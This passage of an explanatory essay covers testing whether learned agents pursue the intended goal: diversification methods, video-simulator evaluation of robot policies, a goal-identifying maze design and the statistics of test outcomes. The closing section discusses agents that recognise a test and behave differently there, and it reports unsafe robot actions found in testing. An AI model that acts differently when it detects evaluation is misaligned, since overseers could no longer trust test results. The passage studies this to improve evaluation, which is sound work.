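DivDis classified 82.4 percent of the worst group correctly on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no exceptions to the spurious correlation, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary pair of classifiers. With four labels, it beat two other methods that used 128. On the original Waterbirds, with settings chosen by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 81.0 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for JTT, the method that retrains on a first model's mistakes.

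DivDis can therefore handle a perfect correlation in the training data, which the earlier methods couldn't. But its unlabelled pictures included plenty of waterbirds on land, because they came from the Waterbirds validation set, in which Sagawa and colleagues had balanced the backgrounds.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much the mix of unlabelled pictures matters. They joined pictures of digits to pictures of vehicles, with zeros always beside cars and ones always beside trucks in training. DivDis worked best when digits and vehicles were unrelated in the unlabelled set, while D-BAT, a similar method, worked best when the training pairs were always reversed there. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points under less suitable mixes. If the unlabelled pictures keep the training correlation intact,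 both methods should do no better than guessing, because heads that fit the labels will also give the same answers on those pictures.

Using more than two heads did not meaningfully improve results. The type of network and its earlier training mattered more, since the second-best choice scored up to 20 points lower than the best. If none of the heads uses the right feature, adding labels in the second stage cannot fix the problem.

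### Testing robots in edited videos

Video models are one way to build the missing test worlds. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version of the video model Veo 2 adapted to robotics. Given images from a two-armed robot's four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, the model generates what the cameras would see next. A policy can then act inside the video for eight seconds, and people judge whether it succeeded.

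The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

The team then used an image editor to change the scenes, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. A version of Veo generated the other three camera views. To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total.

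For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. The second measure finds the largest real difference in success rate between each condition and any that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences. For two conditions with real success rates of 60 and 50 percent, reversing their order would give 0.10. The reported correlation and rank violation are based on only a handful of conditions. The simulator also predicted differences between policies well when the background changed or toys appeared. Differences with new objects were harder to predict because every policy did badly with them.

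The videos also showed where the robot went when it failed. In one edited scene, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, and the robot approached a banana. According to the Gemini Robotics Team, in a significant portion of the failures with new objects, the policy steered towards something more familiar. The brush scene separates the goal "fetch the named object" from the goal "fetch the object you usually fetch". These goals would lead to the same behavior in a kitchen full of familiar things. People noticed the pattern by watching the videos, since the success score recorded only that the robot had failed.

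Scoring each step of a task separately can distinguish wrong goals from clumsiness. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that clear a table, and had people judge separately whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it. One policy followed the instruction for 94.6 percent of the objects but placed only 12.6 percent correctly. Another followed it for 44.6 percent and placed 0.8 percent. Both would look like failures if scored only on placement, but the first was usually pursuing the right goal.

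Other video simulators have had mixed success. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the simulator's results, as scored by GPT-5, had a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates across six policies. But the simulator replayed each policy's recorded actions, so it didn't have to predict what the policy would do in a new scene. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) let three policies react to the generated pictures, and some of the world models ranked two of the policies in the wrong order.

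Many simulators are also too optimistic, unlike the Veo system. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the models it was compared with often overestimated success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model showed completed tasks after failed grasps, and its success rates were off by 12.92 percentage points on average. The paper's own model was off by 7.08 points. If an optimistic simulator showed the brush landing in the bowl because recordings usually end that way, it could hide a wrong goal.

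### Eight candidate goals and three houses

A few well-chosen worlds can separate many goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an experimenter who can freely choose how a world responds to actions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn as much about an agent's reward as its behaviour can reveal.

Suppose the designer has eight candidates for what her agent pursues. She builds three houses, each with a hall that leads left or right, and puts the eight objects in these places:

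| Object | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Left | Left | Left |
| Red door | Left | Left | Right |
| Rug | Left | Right | Left |
| Lamp | Left | Right | Right |
| Mirror | Right | Left | Left |
| Clock | Right | Left | Right |
| Plant | Right | Right | Left |
| Bookcase | Right | Right | Right |

Each choice rules out half of the remaining candidates, leaving four, then two, then one. Three choices can produce 2³ = 8 patterns, one for each object. An agent that goes left, left, then right is pursuing the red door, provided that it pursues only one of the eight objects and never makes a mistake.

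An agent that habitually turns left would look like a key-seeker. Adding a fourth house solves this because it allows 16 patterns, so the designer can leave "always left" and "always right" unused. An agent that takes the wrong turn by mistake 10 percent of the time produces the correct pattern in three houses only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Using five versions of each house and taking the majority result for each raises this to about 97 percent.

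Mixed goals are harder to detect. An agent might value the red door, the rug and the mirror equally, ignore the key, and go wherever it sees more of what it values. In each of the three houses, two of those three objects are on the left, so the agent goes left every time, as a key-seeker would. Mixed goals may be common, since the maze agents tested on pairs of objects often valued both a colour and a shape. The prudent CoinRun agent had a mixed goal by design, because it trained on the average of two reward functions.

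To detect this agent, the designer could put the key on one side and the other seven objects on the opposite side. The agent would then walk away from the key. But an agent that does seek keys but also slightly likes each of the other objects might do the same, so one such failure wouldn't show that the agent ignores keys.

The designer also can't use the three houses to identify a goal that isn't in the table. An agent that follows a draught or a shimmer on the floor will still produce one of the eight patterns, and the designer will attribute the wrong goal to the agent.

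Checking for the intended goal is easier than identifying a wrong one. The designer can put the key on a randomly chosen side in each new house, independently of everything else. An agent that ignores the key will go to the correct side half the time, whatever goal it is pursuing, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so in ten houses in a row. The designer doesn't need a list of candidate goals for this test, but must be sure that nothing else in the house varies with the key's position.

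### What 300 successes leave open

Suppose the agent goes to the key in all 300 of these random houses. If it fails in a fraction p of such houses, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

With p = 0.01, this is about 0.049, so an agent that fails 1 percent of the time would have a perfect record in about one test out of twenty. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 300 successes rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent. A 1 percent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million houses. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 houses without a failure.

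Robot tests are usually much smaller. Tseng and colleagues used 36 or 37 starting positions for each policy, and even 37 successes out of 37 would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 8 percent. NVIDIA's developer site gives similar examples, using an exact method that calculates both a lower and an upper limit. A robot that succeeds in 90 percent of 70 trials could have a true success rate from 80.5 to 95.9 percent. With 1,030 trials, the range narrows to 88.0 to 91.8 percent.

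These calculations assume that the test houses are a random sample of the houses where the agent will work. Test houses from the red-door generator would not meet this assumption.

### When the generator restores the link

A video model may not separate the key from the red door even when a designer asks it to. Video models often have trouble with rare pairs of objects, and most of the picture-based world models did much worse when the task changed from Push-T to Avoid-T.

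One test by Tseng and colleagues comes close to this case. Their video model trained on 381 hours of a robot putting utensils in one bin and rubbish in another. They then used the model to evaluate three policies that had learned the opposite arrangement with the same table and objects.

When the model replayed the real robot's actions, its results matched reality as well as before, with a correlation of 0.962 compared with 0.959 for the usual arrangement. When the policies reacted to the generated pictures, the correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.870, and the rank violation rose from 0.022 to 0.171. The model could apparently show a spoon going into the rubbish bin if the recorded movements took it there, but it was less reliable when its own pictures influenced the next movement. Tseng and colleagues attribute the drop to the video model working outside its training data. They don't report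 whether objects drifted back towards their usual bins, and three policies are too few to measure the drop precisely.

The system automatically checks its videos by having the network that generates pictures from actions also estimate the actions from the pictures. If the estimates differ too much from what the policy did, the program stops the attempt. Without this check, the correlation over all seven policies fell from 0.929 to 0.871, and the unfamiliar arrangement was affected most. The check catches a video that no longer follows the robot's movements, but it wouldn't catch a red door that appeared beside the key while the robot moved exactly as commanded.

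Rebuilding some of the scenes with real objects, as Google DeepMind did, is a more reliable safeguard, but the designer then has to prepare test worlds by hand again. Rebuilding scenes also can't cover every case. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator that agrees with reality for familiar policies may still misrank a policy that visits new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

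### Agents that recognize a test

The lemma by Friedl and colleagues also applies to test worlds. If a designer keeps only agents that behave perfectly in both the training and test houses, she has in effect enlarged the training set. The agents could still have any goal that leads to the same behaviour in all of those houses, including "go to the key in bare houses and to the red door in furnished ones".

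An agent can have such a goal without deceiving anyone if it responds to some feature that distinguishes tests from ordinary levels, such as the smooth texture of an edited picture. An agent that can reason in words might also work out that it is in a test and act accordingly. None of these robot studies tested for either possibility. The Gemini Robotics Team found some reassuring evidence when it searched for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both behaviours recurred with real props, so they didn't depend on the scenes being generated.

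The three-house test would be easy to recognize, because no training house has its contents sorted into two groups. A counterfactual world that copies an ordinary training house and moves only the key would be harder to spot, but it would reveal less about a wrong goal. If the agent went to the key's old location, it could be pursuing the red door, the rug in front of the door or the location itself.
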